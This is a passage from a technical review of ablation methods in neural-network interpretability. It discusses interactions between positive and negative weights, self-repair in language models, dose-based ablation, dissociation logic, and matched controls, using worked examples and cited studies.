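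v(both) − v(positive only) − v(negative only) + v(neither) = 0.7 − (−0.2) − 0 + 0 = 0.9

The rectifier causes all of the interaction. In the pre-activation, the positive weights contribute −0.2 to the difference between A and B and the negative weights contribute +0.9, which adds up to 0.7. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for language models. The interaction depends on how far the intervention moves the network's activity and on how sharply the later computation curves. It vanishes if everything downstream is a weighted sum plus a constant, so the positive and negative weights don't interact in a class unit's score on any fixed image.

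When there is an interaction, the Shapley value from game theory is a principled way to divide the total. Starting with no weights, we add the groups one at a time, and each group's value is the average change it makes over every possible order. If the positive weights go in first, they move the difference between A and B from 0 to −0.2, and the negative weights then raise it by 0.9. If the negative weights go in first, they change nothing, and the positive weights then add 0.7. The averages are 0.25 for the positive weights and 0.45 for the negative weights, which add up to the total of 0.7.

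| What is being explained | Replacement | Positive weights | Negative weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for A minus output for B | Zero | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Output for A minus output for B | Average | −0.025 | 0.725 | 0.7 |
| Output for A alone | Zero | 1.15 | −0.05 | 1.1 |

The negative weights account for most of the preference for A over B, yet they slightly reduce the response to A. Both statements are true because preference and response are different measures. A paper that reports only that "positive weights matter more" omits the measure and the replacement value, and changing either could reverse the claim.

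With only two groups, Shapley values take little compute because they need just four measurements per unit: intact, without positive input weights, without negative input weights, and without both. Publishing all four is useful because the average doesn't show how large the interaction was.

In large networks, interactions can change how components rank in importance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the importance of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, in two ways. They put a head's value from an altered prompt into a normal run, and its normal value into an altered run. Without interactions, the two results would be equal. When the prompts differed by a single word, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 medium, the correlation could be as low as 0.15. In GPT-2 small, replacing all 144 heads did less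 damage than replacing the 26 that earlier work had identified as the circuit for this task.

### Removing every part of a small network

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found an especially clear case of interaction between excitation and inhibition. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. Its average score was 337, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person. They removed each neuron and each connection individually, then tested about 70,000 combinations to estimate Shapley values.

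Removing neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections did no harm, but removing only its inhibitory connection to itself did more damage than removing any other single connection in the network.

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". An input neuron excites it, and its self-inhibition holds it down. Without the self-inhibition, neuron 0 overpowers the other outputs and the player stops moving. Removing the excitatory connection as well restores the score. Removing only the excitatory connection makes little difference, so tests of single connections missed its role. However, it received a large negative Shapley value, while the self-inhibition received the highest value of any connection.

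An experimenter who deleted only the inhibition would conclude that it is vital to playing the game. It is vital only because of the excitation that it cancels, and Fakhar and Hilgetag note that evolution could have simply removed that excitation instead. The same could be true of any unit whose negative weights seem indispensable. (The mechanism here is less certain than the scores. Neuron 0 takes the largest of its weighted inputs rather than their sum, so a severed connection that passes on a zero can still raise its activity if the other inputs are negative.)

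### Self-repair in language models

Ablating a hidden unit's weights also changes the inputs of later units, whose responses may offset part of the damage. Researchers who study language models call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This surprised them because it happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might encourage backups. They also found that late layers tend to lower the score of the most likely next word.

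Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared how much a head directly adds to the score of the correct next word with how far that score falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the network have compensated for the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied widely from word to word, and ablating a head sometimes raised the score. They concluded that a single explanation was unlikely and described two mechanisms.

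Normalization is one source of compensation. Before computing its scores, a language model divides its running total by a measure of the total's size. Ablating a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. How often the total shrinks depends on the replacement value. For one head, on the words where it contributed most, the total shrank in 91% of cases with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda therefore suggest either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization fixed.

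In the other mechanism, later neurons partly cancel an earlier signal. Suppose a head adds x to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving a net effect of 0.3x. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x. The later neuron has only stopped subtracting, but it looks as if the network has repaired 0.7x of the damage.

### Ablation as a dose

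Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of fixed opposition accounts for what looks like self-repair. They varied the signal in steps because an ordinary ablation gives only two measurements, before and after. Two measurements can't distinguish a backup that switches on only after damage from a component whose contribution always changes in proportion to the signal it receives.

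They gave four language models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, pairs of statements that were identical except for one fact, which made one statement true and the other false. The models had to answer "true" or "false". In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. They then set the core's activity to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

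where m is the midpoint between the core's activity on the two statements of a pair, and Δ is its activity on the other statement minus its activity on the current one. At a dose of λ = 1 the core behaves normally. At 0 it carries no information about which statement it is, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite statement. At each dose, they measured how much each later component contributed to the correct answer.

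A backup with a switch would contribute a constant amount until the signal fell below some level, and then more. Instead, the contributions followed nearly straight lines:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes independently of the core, and γ is the strength of its link to the core. A component with negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the core's signal, and one with positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

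Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then checked them at ½ and −½, where R² was between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The size of a component's slope also correlated with how closely its input weights matched the core's output weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), which suggests that the opposition is built into the trained network. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. The earlier figure of 30% concerned whole attention heads and a different intervention, so this result doesn't refute it.

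Every standard ablation is also a dose, whether or not the experimenter knows its size. Fixing the core at a value v corresponds to

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

In the worked unit, A is the current stimulus and B is the other one. The negative weights contribute −0.1 for A and −1.0 for B, so zeroing them gives a dose of 1.2 and mean ablation gives a dose of 0.1. Zeroing therefore leaves the signal that separates A from B slightly stronger than normal, while mean ablation almost removes it. The positive weights contribute 1.3 for A and 1.5 for B. Zeroing them gives a dose of 14, and even mean ablation gives a dose of 6.5, far outside the range between the two stimuli. The same ablation procedure can therefore produce doses that differ more than tenfold.

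In the language models, mean ablation gave an average dose of zero, but the dose reached 5.1 for some pairs. Resampling from a balanced set of statements gave doses near 1 or −1, roughly at random. Some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda reported may come from uncontrolled doses like these.

### Are there dormant backups?

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe self-repair differently, as the activation of dormant backups. In the Mary and John task, three heads in GPT-2 small are mainly responsible for copying the right name. Ablating them changes the score margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

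To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much the effect of ablating each head grew after the main heads were removed. This measure separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the growth depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the network is disturbed.

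This is good evidence that the backups exist, but a fixed slope could produce the same result. Suppose a main component contributes x, which is normally 1, and another contributes 0.7 − 0.7x.

| Ablated | Total contribution | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Second component | 1 | 0 |
| Main component | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

The slope is −0.7 throughout, so nothing has switched on, even though the second component looks completely dormant in the intact network and the joint damage is more than three times the sum of the separate damages.

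A rectified unit with a negative weight from the main component behaves this way, with output max(0, 0.7 − 0.7x). If its bias is 0.5 instead of 0.7, it outputs zero until x falls below about 0.71 and then becomes active. This is a real switch, though its weights are just as fixed. At x = 0.5 the two versions output 0.35 and 0.15, so testing intermediate doses can distinguish them when the rest of the unit's input is known.

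The example also suggests that compensation should differ between the two signs. Deleting a hidden unit's positive weights lowers its output, so the later units it inhibits are suppressed less, while deleting its negative weights raises its output and suppresses them more. An experimenter can measure how much compensation affects the results by repeating each ablation with the later units held at their original values.

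Ahmad and colleagues also tested their account on the Mary and John task. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed a straight line with a negative slope, and five of those seven were known backups. But the backups' slopes were small, at 0.13 or less in size, compared with 0.89 for a head that suppresses words the model is already predicting. Two other backups had no clear slope. Fixed opposition therefore seems well established for the true-or-false task and less so for the Mary and John task, where researchers first noticed backups. Ahmad and colleagues chose most of their components because they had an obvious link to words about truth, and they accept that some components elsewhere might switch on only after an ablation.

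### Shared paths through normalization

Compensation makes a component look less important than it is. *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) describes the opposite error in convolutional networks that label every position along a sequence, such as a genome. The convolutions feeding each output cover only a limited stretch of the sequence, and engineers add blocks of layers to widen it. Some normalization layers compute an average and a spread over the whole sequence, and so pass a summary of it to every position. Removing the added blocks also removes their normalization layers, so the measured effect combines the loss of the wider view with the loss of part of the summary.

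A network trained from the start without those blocks can still get the summary from its remaining normalization layers. On simulated genomes, ablating the blocks cost 0.351 in accuracy, whereas training without them cost only 0.042, a ratio of 8.3. On real human genomes the ratio was 16.1. Some gap is normal, because a retrained network can adapt. To find out how much the shared path adds, Tian changed only the type of normalization:

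| Normalization | Summary of the whole sequence? | Cost by ablation | Cost by retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.42 | 0.37 | 1.1 |
| Per position | No | 0.44 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| Batch, with fixed averages | No | 0.47 | 0.37 | 1.3 |
| Instance | Yes | 0.42 | 0.04 | 9.8 |
| Group | Yes | 0.41 | 0.05 | 9.1 |

This is a convincing control because everything else about the networks stayed the same. The summary is useful mainly when long stretches share one label, and is of little use once the label changes about ten times per sequence.

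Sign-specific ablation avoids this mistake because it deletes weights and leaves the normalization layers in place, but normalization can still distort the results. Batch normalization normally uses averages fixed after training, which causes no trouble. If an experimenter leaves it in training mode, it recomputes each unit's average and subtracts it, which makes zeroing and mean ablation give the same result and hides any change in that average. Group normalization computes its statistics over several channels, so deleting one channel's negative weights also changes the outputs of the other channels in its group. Holding the normalization statistics at their values from a run of the intact network prevents both problems.

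## What a difference between the two ablations can establish

Suppose deleting a unit's positive weights changes its behavior more than deleting its negative weights does, and neither the replacement value nor compensation explains the difference. An experimenter could draw several conclusions from this, and some of them need much more evidence than others. From roughly the weakest to the strongest, they are:

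| Conclusion | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| The weights affect this measure in this network | The measure changes more than it does after a comparable ablation of other weights |
| They are necessary for a function | The function fails without them, whatever reasonable value replaces their inputs |
| They are sufficient for it | The function survives when only these weights and the bias remain |
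| They carry specific content | Deleting them harms one function more than a matched ablation does, while the matched ablation does more harm to another function |
| Training needed them | Networks that have to train without them fail to acquire the function |

The order is not strict in the middle, because weights can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Huang (2026) uses a similar scale in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, from correlation to an account of the mechanism.

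When a unit has only two groups of weights, deleting the positive weights is the same as keeping only the negative ones, so each ablation tests whether the deleted group is necessary and whether the remaining group is sufficient. With zeros as the replacement, the six-input unit loses its preference for stimulus A over B whichever group the experimenter deletes, so each group is necessary and neither is sufficient. With averages, the unit keeps this preference without its positive weights, so the negative weights look sufficient and the positive ones unnecessary. Anyone who claims that a group is necessary should therefore always report the replacement value.

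Weights can also be important without being necessary. Quaia and Krauzlis looked for filters in their face classifier whose weights had the same sign in at least 90% of training runs. Removing these filters lowered performance only a little, apparently because the remaining filters could compensate. The intact model may well have relied on the filters that were removed.

### Single and double dissociations

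If ablating one sign has the larger effect, the experimenter may simply have removed more weight of that sign. Measuring a second function helps. Suppose an ablation lowers a language model's score on grammar by 20 points and its score on science questions by 5. This pattern, called a single dissociation, may mean that the deleted part is involved in grammar. But grammar may instead be the more fragile ability, in which case any ablation of that size would produce the same pattern.

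In a double dissociation, one ablation harms grammar more than science and another harms science more than grammar. Even this pattern can be misleading, as four invented ablations show.

| Ablation | Drop in grammar | Drop in science |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 | 5 |
| Severe | 30 | 40 |
| Aimed at grammar | 30 | 5 |
| Aimed at science | 5 | 30 |

The mild and severe ablations fit the definition, but the severe one is worse on both tests. A single scale of damage could explain them if grammar begins to fail early and science fails faster later on. Suppose both scores depend on one resource r:

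grammar = f(r), science = g(r)

where neither f nor g ever falls as r rises. Whichever ablation leaves less of r must then do at least as much harm to both scores. The two aimed ablations break this rule, so one scale can't explain them. The safest test is therefore to compare the two ablations on each function separately and see whether the order reverses.

A reversal still doesn't show that grammar and science have separate machinery, because they could share most of it and depend on its parts to different degrees.

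### Random sets and floors

Huang's experiments with attention heads in GPT-2 small show how much a careful control can establish. In the main task, the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to predict the fourth. Huang used half of 200 examples to find the five heads whose removal hurt performance most, and the other half to measure the effect of removing them, because heads can rank highly partly by chance.

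Ablating the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. The average drop was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers. No set in either group had as large an effect as the chosen five, so these heads affect copying.

The evidence that they are specific to copying is much weaker. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on an arithmetic task by 0.139, but about 8% of the random sets showed a difference at least as large. In a larger run with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched it. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the specificity test succeeded.

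Arithmetic was a poor choice of second task because GPT-2 small got none of the sums right, so an ablation could not lower its accuracy. Huang used log-probability instead, but it is hard to say what a lower probability for the right answer means when the model can't do the task. Accuracy can also miss effects on copying, where the model scored 99.5%, because an ablation could greatly lower the probability of its answers without changing any of them.

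Huang also found a mistake in an existing program for ablating heads. The program zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed the heads. The effects it measured were almost uncorrelated with those of the correct ablation (correlation 0.057), and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

Random sets of weights can mislead as controls when the experiment concerns a single unit. The contributions of a random mixture of positive and negative weights largely cancel, while ablating weights of one sign shifts the unit's overall activation level. For that reason alone, the one-sign set will usually look more important. A fairer control for the dog unit's largest positive weights would be other positive weights with the same average contribution.

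### Matching the size of the disturbance

An ablation can do damage because the network loses what a part computed, or because any disturbance of that size in that place would do damage. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separated these explanations in an image classifier that combines attention blocks with blocks of another kind, called Mamba. They replaced a block's output x with its average x̄, which adds a disturbance to the signal:

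Δ = x̄ − x

For comparison, they added the same numbers with the channels shuffled. This disturbance has the same size and enters at the same point, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

In the smallest MambaVision model, removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled version lowered it by almost as much. The average difference was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, removing a layer lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled version did, so the test can detect lost content when there is some.

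The near-tie in MambaVision arises partly because removing any single block does little damage. Relative to that damage, the effect of content was about as large as in Swin-T, another attention-only classifier. The result was much clearer when all the attention blocks were removed together: the model lost 20.6 points, against 7.8 for shuffled disturbances that kept the alignment between blocks. Testing only single blocks would have missed most of what the blocks contribute as a group.

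The same idea could work for the weights of one sign. Deleting a set S of weights subtracts Σ wᵢxᵢ over S from the pre-activation. The control would deal the same weights out to the wrong inputs within the set and subtract

Σ w_π(i) xᵢ over S

where π is the shuffle. If the inputs in S have similar averages, this shifts the unit's level by about as much as the real deletion and in the same direction. A difference between the two would then have to come from which inputs had the large weights, and the inequalities that make positive and negative ablations unequal would no longer get in the way.

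### Necessary for everything

A part can pass a test of necessity for one task simply because every task needs it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with circuits, small sets of parts that seem to produce a particular behavior. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models and measured

gap for task A = drop in A without A's circuit − average drop in A without another task's circuit

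A gap near zero means that A's own circuit is no more important to A than the circuits for other tasks are.

With two methods of finding circuits, the average gap was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points for circuits made of attention heads and whole blocks, and 29.4 or 26.8 for circuits made of single neurons. The circuits of heads and blocks had still passed the usual test on most tasks, because removing them did more damage than removing the same number of random parts of the same kind. These circuits matter a great deal, but mostly to all six tasks rather than to one in particular.

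The neuron circuits were more specific than the circuits of heads and blocks, but they were less stable across examples of the same task. With one of the methods, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only 3.9% of the circuit for a typical example, compared with 88.6% for heads and blocks.

For a class unit, the equivalent test is to delete the inputs that matter most to a different class. Suppose an experimenter deletes from the dog unit the inputs with the largest positive weights to the cat unit, and this does as much damage as deleting the inputs with the largest positive weights to the dog unit itself. The deleted inputs then probably carry something that animals have in common rather than anything specific to dogs.

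### Negative pre-activations and grammar

Kong and colleagues ran the best-controlled ablation based on sign. In each layer of three language models, they selected the roughly 1% of neurons whose pre-activations were distributed least like a bell curve. These neurons tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. Kong and colleagues set the neurons' negative pre-activations to zero and left the positive ones unchanged.

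The experiment had two controls. One applied the same change to an equal number of random neurons. The other applied it to the neurons whose distributions were closest to a bell curve, adding more neurons until the model's prediction error on ordinary text had risen by as much as in the main ablation. Matching that rise required changing 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

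Two tests of grammar, BLiMP and TSE, measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one. Eight other tests cover science, common sense, reading and truthfulness. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Model | Neurons changed | BLiMP | TSE | Average of eight other tests |
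|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Selected 1% | 3.7 | 29.2 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Matched 40% | −0.3 | −1.5 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Selected 1% | 5.4 | 30.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Matched 50% | 0.5 | −2.6 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Selected 1% | 1.9 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Matched 20% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

In Llama and Mistral, the main ablation that does more damage to grammar does less damage on most of the other tests, so the results can't be explained by one ablation being more damaging overall. Ablating the selected neurons lowered TSE accuracy to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but ablating the matched group did more damage on seven of the eight other tests. Ablating random neurons lowered the grammar scores by at most 0.3 points.

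This reversal didn't occur in Qwen. Ablating the selected neurons did more damage to grammar, but it also did slightly more damage on average to the other abilities, and the eight tests split four to four. One possible reason is that the ablation was milder. Ablating 2% of the neurons was enough to double the perplexity, a measure of prediction error, in Llama and Mistral, but Qwen required 5%. Repeating the tests in Qwen with 5% of the neurons ablated would show whether a larger ablation produces the reversal.

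Matching the ablations on total prediction error also makes opposite patterns easier to find. If two ablations add the same total error and one adds more on determiners such as "the", the other must add more elsewhere. The reversal is still informative, because both ablations could have distributed the error in the same way, but it would be more convincing if it also appeared under another matching rule.

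The behavior of the selected neurons is consistent with the result. One neuron in Pythia 1.4B, another language model, spread similar inputs furthest apart when they were largely grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs it separated most, both pre-activations were negative, so setting them to zero erases the difference between them. Another neuron separated "and" from other words, and a third picked out past-tense verbs.

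Kong and colleagues also tried to show that the ablation does more damage to layers that rely more on such pairs. They found a correlation in Llama but treat it as only suggestive, because the ablation is bound to harm a pair with two negative values more than any other kind.

The dissociation is between two groups of neurons that both had their negative values removed. It shows that the negative range of the selected neurons matters for grammar, but not that their positive range matters less. Removing the positive values raised prediction error more than removing the negative ones did. To attribute grammar to one sign, an experimenter would have to remove positive values from the same neurons, match the total damage and compare the grammar scores.

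Kong and colleagues also reversed the sign of the selected neurons' negative outputs without changing their size. Doing this to 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277. They conclude that the sign itself carries essential information. That seems right, but reversing a value moves it twice as far as setting it to zero, so some extra damage was to be expected.

The ablation removes only part of each unit's range and leaves the weights of both signs in place, so none of this is evidence about negative input weights.

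### What a network uses and what it needed to learn

Ablating a trained network can show what that network relies on. Whether it had to learn to work that way is a separate question, and for some years studies of class-selective units mixed the two up. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos pointed out that ablation removes a unit from a network whose training assumed that the unit would be there. They changed the training instead. For each unit they computed

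SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average response to its favorite class and μ_rest its average response to all the others. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then added the average of this index to the training objective, so that they could reward or penalize selectivity directly:

loss = classification loss − α · (average SI)

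Penalizing selectivity with α = −1 lowered the average selectivity of a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised its accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy, to about 25% at α = 5. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Leavitt and Morcos also checked that the selectivity hadn't shifted from individual units to combinations of units.

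These networks didn't need most of the selectivity they normally learn. But the experiment can't show that an ordinary trained network doesn't use its selective units, because the penalized network may have learned a different solution. Ablation and altered training test different things, so neither can replace the other.

A network can depend on its negative range for grammar even if it didn't need one to learn grammar. In Llama and Mistral, grammar depends heavily on the negative range of a few neurons. But older language models with rectifiers discard negative pre-activations altogether, so, as Kong and colleagues note, they must learn grammar by some other mechanism.

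Whether negative weights are necessary depends on the part of the network. A rectified network as a whole needs some, for example to compute XOR. The output layer of a softmax classifier needs none, because adding a large enough constant to all of each hidden unit's outgoing weights makes them positive without changing any prediction. So even if deleting the negative weights in that layer badly damages a particular network, the damage doesn't show that the layer needed negative weights.

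### Objects and context

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce conclude that positive weights emphasize objects and negative weights encode context. Their ablations show that weights of both signs affect a class unit's preferred image. The object still appears when the negative weights are removed but not when the positive ones are, so the positive weights are necessary for it and, together with the bias, sufficient. However, when all the weights of one sign are removed, one would expect much of this anyway from the arithmetic of a rectified network.

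The evidence for specific content is closer to a single dissociation. Positive ablations also change the image much more overall than negative ones do, so the two might differ only in how much damage they cause, with mild damage changing the background and severe damage destroying the object as well. The frequency results have the same problem. The order of the two effects would reverse only if negative ablations changed the high frequencies more than positive ablations did.

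The missing comparison is between ablations that change the image equally. An experimenter would delete all of a unit's negative weights, measure how much the resulting images differ from the intact unit's images, and find the weaker positive ablation that produces the same overall difference. If positive weights encode the object, even this weak ablation should damage the object more than the background. If it leaves the object intact and changes the background, the amount of damage explains the published contrast better than the sign of the weights does. The gradual ablations that Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce ran should already supply most of the images. Matching them on more than one measure of difference would be wise, since classifiers partly ignore backgrounds.

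The images made without positive weights also test whether negative weights carry context. If they do, these images should still show some of the intact unit's background. If nothing recognizable remains, the negative weights may be necessary for the background but are not sufficient for it.

Swapping the object or the background in photographs, as proposed earlier, is a more direct test, because a class unit's score is a plain sum. When the photograph changes, the change in score splits exactly into a part that arrives through positive weights and a part that arrives through negative ones. Here is the dog unit from the beginning, starting with the dog on the lawn:

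| Change to the photograph | Through positive weights | Through negative weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car replaces the dog | −7 | −4 | −11 |
| A bare floor replaces the lawn | 0 | +2 | +2 |

This unit shows a perfect double dissociation. Deleting the positive weights reduces its sensitivity to the object by 7, compared with 4 for deleting the negative weights. Deleting the negative weights reduces its sensitivity to the background by 2, compared with 0 for deleting the positive weights. But the input through the negative weights changes twice as much when the object changes as when the background changes. So although context reaches this unit through its negative weights, they don't mainly carry context.

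*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* describes negative weights as preventing false responses to near misses. The difference matters because this role may have little to do with context. For example, a dog unit whose negative weights keep it from responding to wolves and cats would have strong negative contributions whatever the background.

Either claim could prove false when tested across many classes and photographs. The claim that context arrives through negative weights would be false if those weights carried no larger a share of the response to new backgrounds than of the response to new objects. The claim that negative weights mainly carry context would be false if their contribution varied more with the object than with the background, when both changes disturb the hidden layer equally. Both tests should use the difference between two class scores, or weights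 with the class average subtracted, because otherwise the sign of an output weight is partly arbitrary.

Monkey neurons respond more strongly after the background is cleared, which supports the idea that context suppresses their responses but doesn't identify the inputs responsible. Researchers could test whether training needs this division by penalizing any change in a unit's negative contribution when only the background changes. If the resulting classifiers were just as accurate on photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds, that would mean ordinary networks learn the division but don't need it.
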